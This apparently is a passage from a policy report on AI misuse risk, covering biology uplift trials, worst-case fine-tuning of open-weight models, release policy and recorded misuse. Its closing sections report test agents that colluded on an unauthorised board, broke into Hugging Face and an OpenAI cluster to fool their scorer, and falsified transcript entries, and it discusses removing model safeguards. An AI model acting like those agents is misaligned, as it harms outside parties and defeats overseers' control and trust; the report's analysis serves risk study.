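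Righetti compares present conditions with a future in which AI systems coach people in laboratory work and in planning an attack. He defines that future partly by a trial result, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. Where the table has three figures, they are for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and everyone else.

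| Input | Baseline | With AI coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | The same |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Share who would still be caught or stopped | 67%; 33%; 33% | The same |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | The same |
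| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | The same |

The first three inputs give the number of people able to engineer a virus, which rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The next two give the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack, which rises from 0.15 per cent (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) to about 1 per cent (0.15 to 13). The last input converts that chance into expected deaths, which rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are averages over many possible years, most of which have no such epidemic. Righetti values the increase of 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year.

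Multiplying the central inputs does not give these totals, presumably because Righetti ran simulations that draw the inputs from ranges. The share caught or stopped stays the same, which is odd because one of the coaches is supposed to help attackers avoid detection.

Much of the model depends on expert judgement. Official statistics give the number of graduates, and a trial can measure roughly what share of them could make a virus. But so few people have attempted such an attack that nobody can calculate from records how many would try, how many would be stopped or how often an epidemic would follow. Righetti combined case studies, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews, and he accepts that any single assessment relies heavily on subjective judgement. The figures for the AI coaches are also assumptions. For instance, the 11 per cent for science graduates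 is the baseline of 1 per cent plus the 10 points in the definition.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is not independent confirmation because they had seen Righetti's analysis.

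Hong's trial is the obvious source for the share of people who could make a virus. Its best estimate was that access to a model lowered this share by 1.4 percentage points. A gain of 10 points lies outside the rough interval, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of Righetti's threshold. The comparison is loose, because making a harmless virus from supplied materials is different from making influenza.

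### How well experts predicted the trial

Expert elicitation means systematically asking specialists for numerical estimates when data are inadequate. The Hong trial was a rare chance to test it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's primary outcome.

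The median forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent with only the internet and 27 per cent with models. The actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, while superforecasters predicted 8 and 16. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, the groups were small and this was one trial, so the result does not prove that superforecasters are generally better at such questions.

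Experts of the same kinds supply the inputs to risk models that can't be tested. Their error here is a reason to widen the ranges for those inputs, but not simply to lower every estimate, because forecasters have also erred in the opposite direction. Parry and colleagues note that AI models have improved on benchmarks, or standard tests, faster than most forecasters expected.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial with success rates of 25 per cent with models and 5 per cent without, the median forecast rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per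 cent.

The forecasters' and Righetti's estimates are closer in percentage points than as multiples. A 20-point gain roughly doubles the risk in the forecasters' estimates, while a 10-point gain multiplies it by seven in Righetti's. But the forecasters started from a total that includes laboratory accidents, which better-informed novices would hardly affect. The increase in percentage points is 0.4 for the forecasters, 0.5 for Righetti's reviewers and nearly 0.9 for Righetti. These estimates concern different events, and Righetti's scenario includes help with planning.

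### Whether a risk manager can use the number

Matthew Walsh doubted that calculations of this type would be much use. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) starts from a common formula, in which an assessor lists scenarios and gives each a probability and a consequence. AI increases the risk if it raises the probability or the consequence without lowering the other by more. A chatbot plausibly makes some steps easier, but risk managers cannot say whether the increase in risk is acceptable unless they know how much easier.

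Walsh does not expect better data to solve this entirely. Probability and consequence affect each other, because a more severe disease may be harder to obtain and may also provoke a stronger public health response. A tool's performance also does not translate directly into risk. In one of his examples, a machine-learning method gave a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional one, but it took more than a year to develop, during which the traditional method could have gone through many more rounds. The only sure way to test whether an AI tool can design a more dangerous organism is to make the organism, which he thinks nobody should do just to inform a risk analysis.

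Walsh recommends comparing levels of concern instead. The assessor divides a scenario into six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the organism, and rates the chance of success at each as low, medium or high. The most important question is whether AI raises the chance at a step that is now difficult, because help with an easy step changes little. In Walsh's illustrative ratings, the difficult steps are creating and testing the organism. By those ratings, Hong's trial examined the right part of the process, but many of the written exercises did not. Walsh would then use the National Academies' four factors to revise the ranking of particular capabilities.

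Righetti's model estimates the magnitude that Walsh found missing, but the top of its 90 per cent range for the chance of an epidemic with AI coaches is 85 times the bottom. His central estimate meets the $100 billion threshold. The bottom of his range implies 1,200 expected deaths, worth about $10 billion at the same value per death, which is too little to meet the threshold. A manager who had only these totals could justify either decision.

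The comparison between the two scenarios is more reliable than either total. Both scenarios use the same chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the same number of deaths, so an error in either figure changes the totals but not the sevenfold increase. This supports Walsh's preference for relative judgements. The risk model also shows which step a safeguard would affect. For instance, screening orders for synthetic DNA would raise the share of attackers who are stopped, while an AI model's refusals would lower the share able to make a virus.

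However, relative judgements are not enough when a safeguard costs money or blocks useful research. A risk doubles whether it rises from one in a million to two in a million or from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, but only the second rise would justify an expensive response. Ratings of low, medium and high also have the faults that Cox found in risk matrices. A manager could use the steps to decide where to look, and a rough numerical model, with its ranges, to decide how much a safeguard is worth.

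### Later versions and stronger models

A trial's result applies to the models its participants used, which soon become outdated. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the Hong trial. The participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The result is therefore an average over several models and cannot show what the newest one alone could do.

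Stronger models may remove some obstacles and leave others. Hong's participants had particular trouble with the DNA task because the models made mistakes with sequences. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that software agents can now do some biological design work themselves, where earlier models could only explain the steps. An agent that got the sequences right would remove one of the novices' main difficulties, but they would still have to grow the cells themselves. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected slow progress. They predicted that 7 per cent of people with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

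A trial's result may also not apply to derivative versions of the model. Hong's participants used models without the usual filters, so a copy altered only to remove those filters would probably not have helped them much more. A copy that somebody had trained further on biology, or connected to specialised tools, might have. METR's organiser points out that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a model more useful, by which time the trial is over. Changes can also reduce uplift. After Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in the radiological area, the developer added safeguards and tested again, and the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds. But that result would not apply to a copy from which somebody had removed the safeguards.

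Trials are too slow to run on every version of a model. The Hong trial took four people more than a year, though its cost of $1.9 million was comparable to that of a leading biology benchmark. METR's organiser suggests running large trials about every six months and using quicker benchmarks in between. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than the benchmarks suggested, the developer can tighten its safeguards.

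As the organiser acknowledges, this works only if the developer can still change the release. A company that plans to publish the weights needs the trial's results before release, and has to allow for improvements that others will make afterwards.

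## Assessing and releasing a model that others can modify

Anyone with a model's weights can alter them, so a developer who tests a model thoroughly before publishing it may still not have tested the version that somebody misuses. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models is cheap and that many people can do it.

Reports on open-weight models have often measured how many unsafe requests the model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the version the developer released. Before release, they made the most dangerous version they could, as an attacker would, and tested that. In the formula for copied software, s is a misuser's chance of success. Such a test gives a better estimate of s, but still only a minimum.

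The danger posed by the worst modified version of a model depends on who makes it, so assessors have to decide whose skill and budget to imitate. Himmel similarly had to specify an attacker before he could rate his drug-carrying particles.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could train the model further until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

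Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a similar model from scratch. They made a version of the model that almost never refused requests and was about as capable as the original. They trained other versions further in biology, with a web browser to look things up, or in breaking into computers. They did not publish any of them.

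On a set of written questions about planning a biological attack, the released model scored about 0 per cent because it refused to answer, while the version trained in biology scored above the experts' baseline of 20 per cent. The exercise was worthwhile because the released model's score measured its refusals rather than its knowledge.

OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, its own closed model, which it had judged to be below the High threshold. On four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. These results are reassuring only if o3 was a safe reference point, but o3 had outscored most virology experts on troubleshooting questions. OpenAI had also just treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3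 was probably not far below the threshold.

The altered gpt-oss was generally better at biology than open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with a browser. The unaltered gpt-oss, without a browser, scored about the same as at least one other open-weight model on most tests.

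Extra training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level problems from hacking competitions, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model remained below o3. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The altered gpt-oss used its time poorly, had trouble using its tools and dropped promising approaches too soon, and practice on hacking problems did not fix these weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would take 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts unnoticed on a private copy of some software, but probably not on a live system that its owner is monitoring.

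OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of release to be small, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

### Whether it was the worst case

The "worst case" that Wallace and colleagues tested was only the worst version their team managed to make. They acknowledge that they had limited training data, simple tools, and no examples of undiscovered flaws in real software. They also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match, and some of their biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. Their result probably overstates the risk from a novice working alone and understates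 the risk from a state.

The team altered gpt-oss but did not have the capacity to alter the other open models. It could therefore compare two unaltered models, which performed roughly equally, or an altered gpt-oss with an unaltered rival, which favoured gpt-oss. Marginal risk depends on how the most dangerous version of gpt-oss compares with the most dangerous versions of its rivals, and nobody made that comparison. Wallace and colleagues reason that the rivals would also have improved, which would shrink gpt-oss's lead. That is likely, but some models may gain more from extra training than others.

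OpenAI was also assessing its own product. METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside but did not attempt a full assessment of the model's abilities or consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

The reassuring conclusion applies only to one model, judged by the standards of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. They also warned developers that risk can build up gradually over successive releases, which an assessment of marginal risk alone can miss.

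Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found the open models it tested quite comparable in ability to frontier models. But she considers getting information out of a model only one small step towards an attack, and Peppin and colleagues took a similar view of written plans. Assessors therefore need evidence from uplift trials as well as worst-case tests.

### How many developers do this

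Few developers seem to test open-weight models in a way that suits open release. In the RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, most of them designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four evaluation approaches proportionate to those risks. They then reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four requirements, and most met none.

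This count covers testing practices, so the other 36 families are not necessarily dangerous. An expensive test may not be worthwhile for a small model that can do little harm. But without some evidence about altered versions, outsiders can't tell which of the untested families are harmless.

Cost is one likely reason for the gap. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, and a university laboratory cannot spend that much to imitate one. Testing altered copies after release is no easier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the computing cost of tests that involve tampering, and notes that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a Hugging Face search for one common type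 of altered model, in which refusals have been removed, lists more than 8,000 models. Even at an assumed $1,000 per test, checking them all would cost more than $8 million, and people would keep uploading more.

Some modified versions of a model are risky even though nobody meant any harm. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance, as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports. A hospital that trains an open model on its own records could therefore lose some safeguards without noticing. The two companies advise users to check a cryptographic signature, which shows whether a file is the one the developer published. Testing the file's behaviour cannot establish this. Signatures help protect honest users from tampered copies, but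 they do not deter people who want a tampered copy to misuse.

### What the rules ask about modified versions

The most detailed American guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers large general-purpose models that have dangerous abilities or that somebody could easily modify to have them, even if the developer has added safeguards. This definition deals with the problem in WHO's phrase about minor modification, because assessors start from what the model could become.

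NIST asks developers to fine-tune the model during testing to get the best performance they can on the relevant tasks. If an attacker could spend more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results. Testers should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to direct access to the weights. The developer should also consider leaving a margin of safety between the risk it measured and the risk it would accept, because people will learn new ways to improve the model after release. The margin should be larger for harms that are more severe or less certain.

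Suppose a developer decides not to publish any model that can complete more than 50 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks. The version it modified itself completes 40 per cent, but outside teams have typically added 15 percentage points to earlier models within a year of release. The developer should therefore expect 55 per cent and keep the weights private. NIST gives no such figures, so each developer has to choose its own limit and margin.

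The guidance is voluntary and leaves out smaller specialised models, although, according to the draft, people can misuse many of them too. NIST took comments on the draft until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026. The draft rests partly on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked within days of the draft's publication.

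European rules have more force. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out a way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic misuser would. They also agree to use safeguards that can withstand attack, including by further training, and to take account of how they will release the model. The code is still voluntary in December 2026, but the duties behind it are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

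The Commission's guidelines set a rough threshold at which anyone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties for the modification: the extra training must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the extra training would have to exceed 10²⁵, which only a large company could afford. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this. The threshold spares small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but computing is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a change makes a model. In practice, the original developer still has to foresee harmful modifications.

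The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued on 2 June, directed officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners receive it. The scheme applies to models that a classified test identifies as having advanced cyber abilities. The order rules out using this part to require licences for publishing models. It does not address derivative versions or mention open weights.

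MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that little was known about the resulting programme, except that it apparently excludes open-weight models (*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Unless officials have since changed this, the programme reviews only models that developers can withdraw after release.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withhold the full model. OpenAI made the idea well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. In February OpenAI described the model but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August while looking for signs of misuse, found no strong evidence of it, and published the full model in November.

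GPT-2 was harmless by later standards, so the absence of misuse is weak evidence that staged release worked. Two researchers at Brown University had also published their own copy of the full-size model in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI could delay the next version but could not take back a version it had already released.

NIST suggests a different sequence, in which the developer first hosts the model, then widens access gradually, and publishes the weights last, if at all. A developer can reverse every step except publishing the weights. Hosting the model lets the developer see how often people attempt misuse and which safeguards they get past, but it reveals little about how they would modify the weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advised the government on open weights in 2024, noted that research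 on a model's effects on society can take weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer that hosts a model for only two weeks before publishing it will probably learn about little beyond the crude forms of misuse.

Restricted access can also be the final stage. In April 2026, about two months before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic released Mythos to about 50 organisations. It expanded access to about 200 on the day of the June executive order, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports. Restricting access is meant to let defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

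Each additional user also adds some risk. If every organisation has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one such failure is about 5 per cent with 50 organisations and 18 per cent with 200. Anthropic can close an abused account, though, so such a failure is far less serious than a leak of the weights.

Deciding who gets access is also difficult. The executive order gives the government a part in selecting trusted partners but, as Mondaq points out, no criteria for selecting them. Large companies are easy to vet, so they may get access while a small hospital or an independent researcher waits. Guerra recommends defining precisely who counts as a legitimate user and ensuring that those users have the most powerful tools they need. She points to human genome data, where researchers' access is already managed because of privacy concerns.

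### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Filtering should outlast a trained refusal if the model never learns the dangerous material, but the results from 2025 are mixed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity documents and roughly halved its use of several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been cut in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had no substantial effect. They suggest that an attacker might also gain little by adding biological data back, but they did not test this.

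Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had more success in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data that included documents related to biological threats and others on data with those documents filtered out. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood less than a tenth as much. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

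The two results are compatible. OpenAI cut the training data in a broad category of biology by half, so its model still learned from the rest, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the data in a narrow category. Their models were also much smaller than gpt-oss, and an attacker with a seven-figure budget could train on far more than 300 million tokens. Filtering therefore looks useful against people with modest means, especially if the missing information is hard to find online. It is less useful against someone who gives the model a browser and knows what to search for.

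Filtering training data suits biology better than coding, where the dangerous skills overlap much more with ordinary ones. OpenAI's test gives some evidence of this overlap, because its altered model failed at hacking mostly through general weaknesses, such as poor planning and clumsy use of tools. Developers are working hard to fix these weaknesses for ordinary customers, and a better general coding agent will probably be better at attacks too, even if its developer filters out security documents.

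### How much time a restriction buys

Keeping one model's weights private delays misuse only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

In four months, a browser company can find and patch hundreds of flaws and update most users. A full 30-day government review takes only a quarter of that time. But the largest trial of novices in a laboratory took more than a year to organise and run. By the time such a trial of a new closed model ended, an open model of similar ability would probably be available. Replacing old hospital equipment or developing a vaccine usually takes even longer.

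The time is most useful if people spend it on defences outside the model. Guerra's team recommends several layers against a pandemic-scale attack, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, responding quickly, and tracing an attack to its source. She thinks a model's safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow down a state with a weapons programme, though early detection and the threat of being identified might deter such a state.

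The lag is an average over many abilities, so an open model may match a closed one at writing code long before it matches it at laboratory planning, or the reverse. It also reflects a period when anyone could use most leading models over the internet. Some open developers may have trained their models on the answers of closed ones, a practice called distillation. MacCarthy mentions allegations that Chinese developers did this with American models. If distillation is a large part of how open models catch up, restricting access to closed models could lengthen the lag, because rivals would have fewer answers to train on. No one has yet measured by how much.

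The benefit of withholding a model's weights also depends on how the model compares with existing open ones. The developer of the best closed model can delay open access to similar capabilities by about four months. If a model is only as good as existing open ones, withholding it causes almost no delay, which was OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss.

Governments can also use the lag as a warning period. NTIA observed in 2024 that the abilities of closed models are a good guide to what open models will later be able to do. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a summary of the agency's advice, NTIA wanted officials to track the lag and consider measures such as restricting access if the evidence justified them. An official who sees a closed model break into a test network can assume that a downloadable model will do the same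 within months, and can start warning the owners of similar networks.

### The dispute over open weights

On 24 July 2026, companies published a letter urging American policymakers not to ban open weights. CBS News counts more than 70 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, while the copy on Nvidia's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200. The companies argue that open models let universities and small firms build on advanced AI without training their own, prevent customers from becoming dependent on one provider, and keep prices down.

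They also argue that open weights can improve safety. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and many independent researchers can find more faults than one company can. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if the world relies on a few of them, a failure in one can have widespread effects. They acknowledge in the letter that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.

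Some evidence supports the argument about defenders. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July, the safeguards of leading closed models wrongly flagged the company's work as an attack and blocked it, so its staff turned to open-weight models. Vetted access to a closed model might have solved the problem, but Hugging Face would have needed it in advance.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker, because users of a faulty program want the corrected version, while someone misusing a model will keep the old one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter a few days later. He disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that people run open models on and Anthropic sells access to closed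 models.

The main argument for a higher bar is that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that misuse would then cost victims £10 million a month. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after two months, the expected loss is £1 million. If it publishes the weights and the misuse lasts two years, the expected loss is £12 million. Publication would then have to bring at least £11 million more in benefits than hosting.

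Now suppose somebody else will publish an equally dangerous model after four months whatever this developer does. Publishing the weights then adds only two months of misuse, and the extra expected loss falls to £1 million. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what other developers will do. People who expect rivals to publish anyway see little point in restraint, but it makes much more sense to those who think governments and companies could coordinate.

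The two sides also differ on when to act. The letter calls for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a reasonable policy for a hosted model, but for published weights it faces the Collingridge dilemma, because copies would spread before there was evidence of harm.

Several writers look for a middle position. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports openness where people can manage the risks responsibly, along with investment in society's readiness. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for stronger safeguards, more resilient societies, and standards that set clear thresholds for open release. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* would rather base rules on evidence about increasingly capable models than treat open models as the problem. These positions are compatible with worst-case testing, which could supply the evidence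 and show whether a model exceeds a threshold, but none of them settles where the threshold should be.

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but would forbid particular ones that fail a safety assessment. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only honest users. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and that the law can bind the companies that provide these services. Such a ban would probably keep a dangerous model from many casual misusers. It would work much better if the assessment came before publication, because a group that had already downloaded the model and owned suitable computers would need neither service.

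## Recorded misuse, and harm by software agents that nobody intended

The companies behind the July letter want protections to respond to demonstrated harms, so it matters who can demonstrate them. Companies that host models can search their customers' conversations for misuse, and they have provided some of the most detailed accounts of it. Unlike trials or tests, these accounts describe people pursuing their own aims, but they cover only services where someone looked for misuse.

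### Misuse that a provider can see

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which it estimated that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers, whom Anthropic suspected of working for a state, chose about 30 organisations to target and approved the main steps. They got into only a few of the organisations, and Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work.

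Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, every type of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa. People still chose the targets, but the group's AI agents rebuilt its malware when security products detected it.

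Anthropic concludes that a sophisticated attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. If so, assessors should rate criminals and lone operators as more likely to succeed than before. But Anthropic had no comparison group to show what these people would have managed with a rival model or no model at all. The cases are therefore good evidence of how people used Claude, but only weak evidence that it made them more capable.

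Banning an account can also come too late. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

### Five biological research projects

The same disclosure includes five cases in which scientists used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Two projects were on chikungunya and bird flu, one was on relatives of the smallpox virus, and two were on venoms and toxins. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

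Research can be of concern under WHO's definition even if nobody intends harm, so these are records of dual-use research rather than of misuse. Anthropic did establish that users had evaded its ban on customers in certain countries, some through resellers. It sees the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers get around its controls, not that a biological attack is imminent. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

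Anthropic's filters had mixed success. They confined the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. They also blocked a grant application for the chikungunya work, but the platform that served those scientists began sending refused requests to a competitor's model. The platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban.

The toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons. A filter can screen the content of a request but cannot detect a scientist's purpose in making it. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to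 build biological weapons*.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement of the five projects because it withheld details, though it had good reason to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. The chikungunya case also shows that a provider has much less power than a research funder, since Anthropic could refuse to help with the application but couldn't withhold funding for the experiment.

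### Why most recorded cases involve closed models

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), observes that most documented criminal activity has so far used closed models. Its examples come from reports by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which run closed models as services. RUSI still wants police and policymakers to prepare before criminals routinely use open models.

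There is often no way to tell whether someone running an open model on their own computer is a researcher, a criminal or an extremist, as the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's site The Strategist points out.

Suppose criminals misuse hosted models 500 times and private copies 500 times. If providers detect and publish 10 per cent of the hosted cases, and investigators find and publish 1 per cent of the private ones, the public record will contain 50 hosted cases and five private ones. Hosted models will account for about 91 per cent of recorded misuse, although their true share is half.

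The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can reverse this calculation to correct the record. Closed models may in fact attract more criminals, since the best of them are more capable and need no special hardware. But a lack of recorded cases is very weak evidence that an open model adds little risk.

The record of hosted misuse is incomplete too. Resellers hide who the customer is, and some business services keep no conversations for a provider to search. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they cannot show what typical misuse looks like. Some users would be hard to classify anyway. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build targeting software also ran a separate model on an internal network, and Anthropic could see only the work done with Claude.

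Police could reduce the bias by recording which models they find on seized computers. Investigators learned about Islamic State's drones in much the same way, from equipment and papers the group left behind.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and intended each agent to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 went on to attack the model-sharing site Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

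The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led OpenAI to the agents.

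These models write out their reasoning before they act, which gave investigators some evidence of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

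Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in, even though many described it in their reasoning as outside their task. A few declined. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The share of agents that joined is therefore a poor guide to how the models behave for ordinary customers.

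Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment and had more than a thousand transcripts, but they spent only six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their account, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale.

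OpenAI also had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance. They had the affected system rebuilt, and testing resumed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company already knew what had happened when it improved its monitoring.

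### AISI's 122 test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later that month, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
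|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

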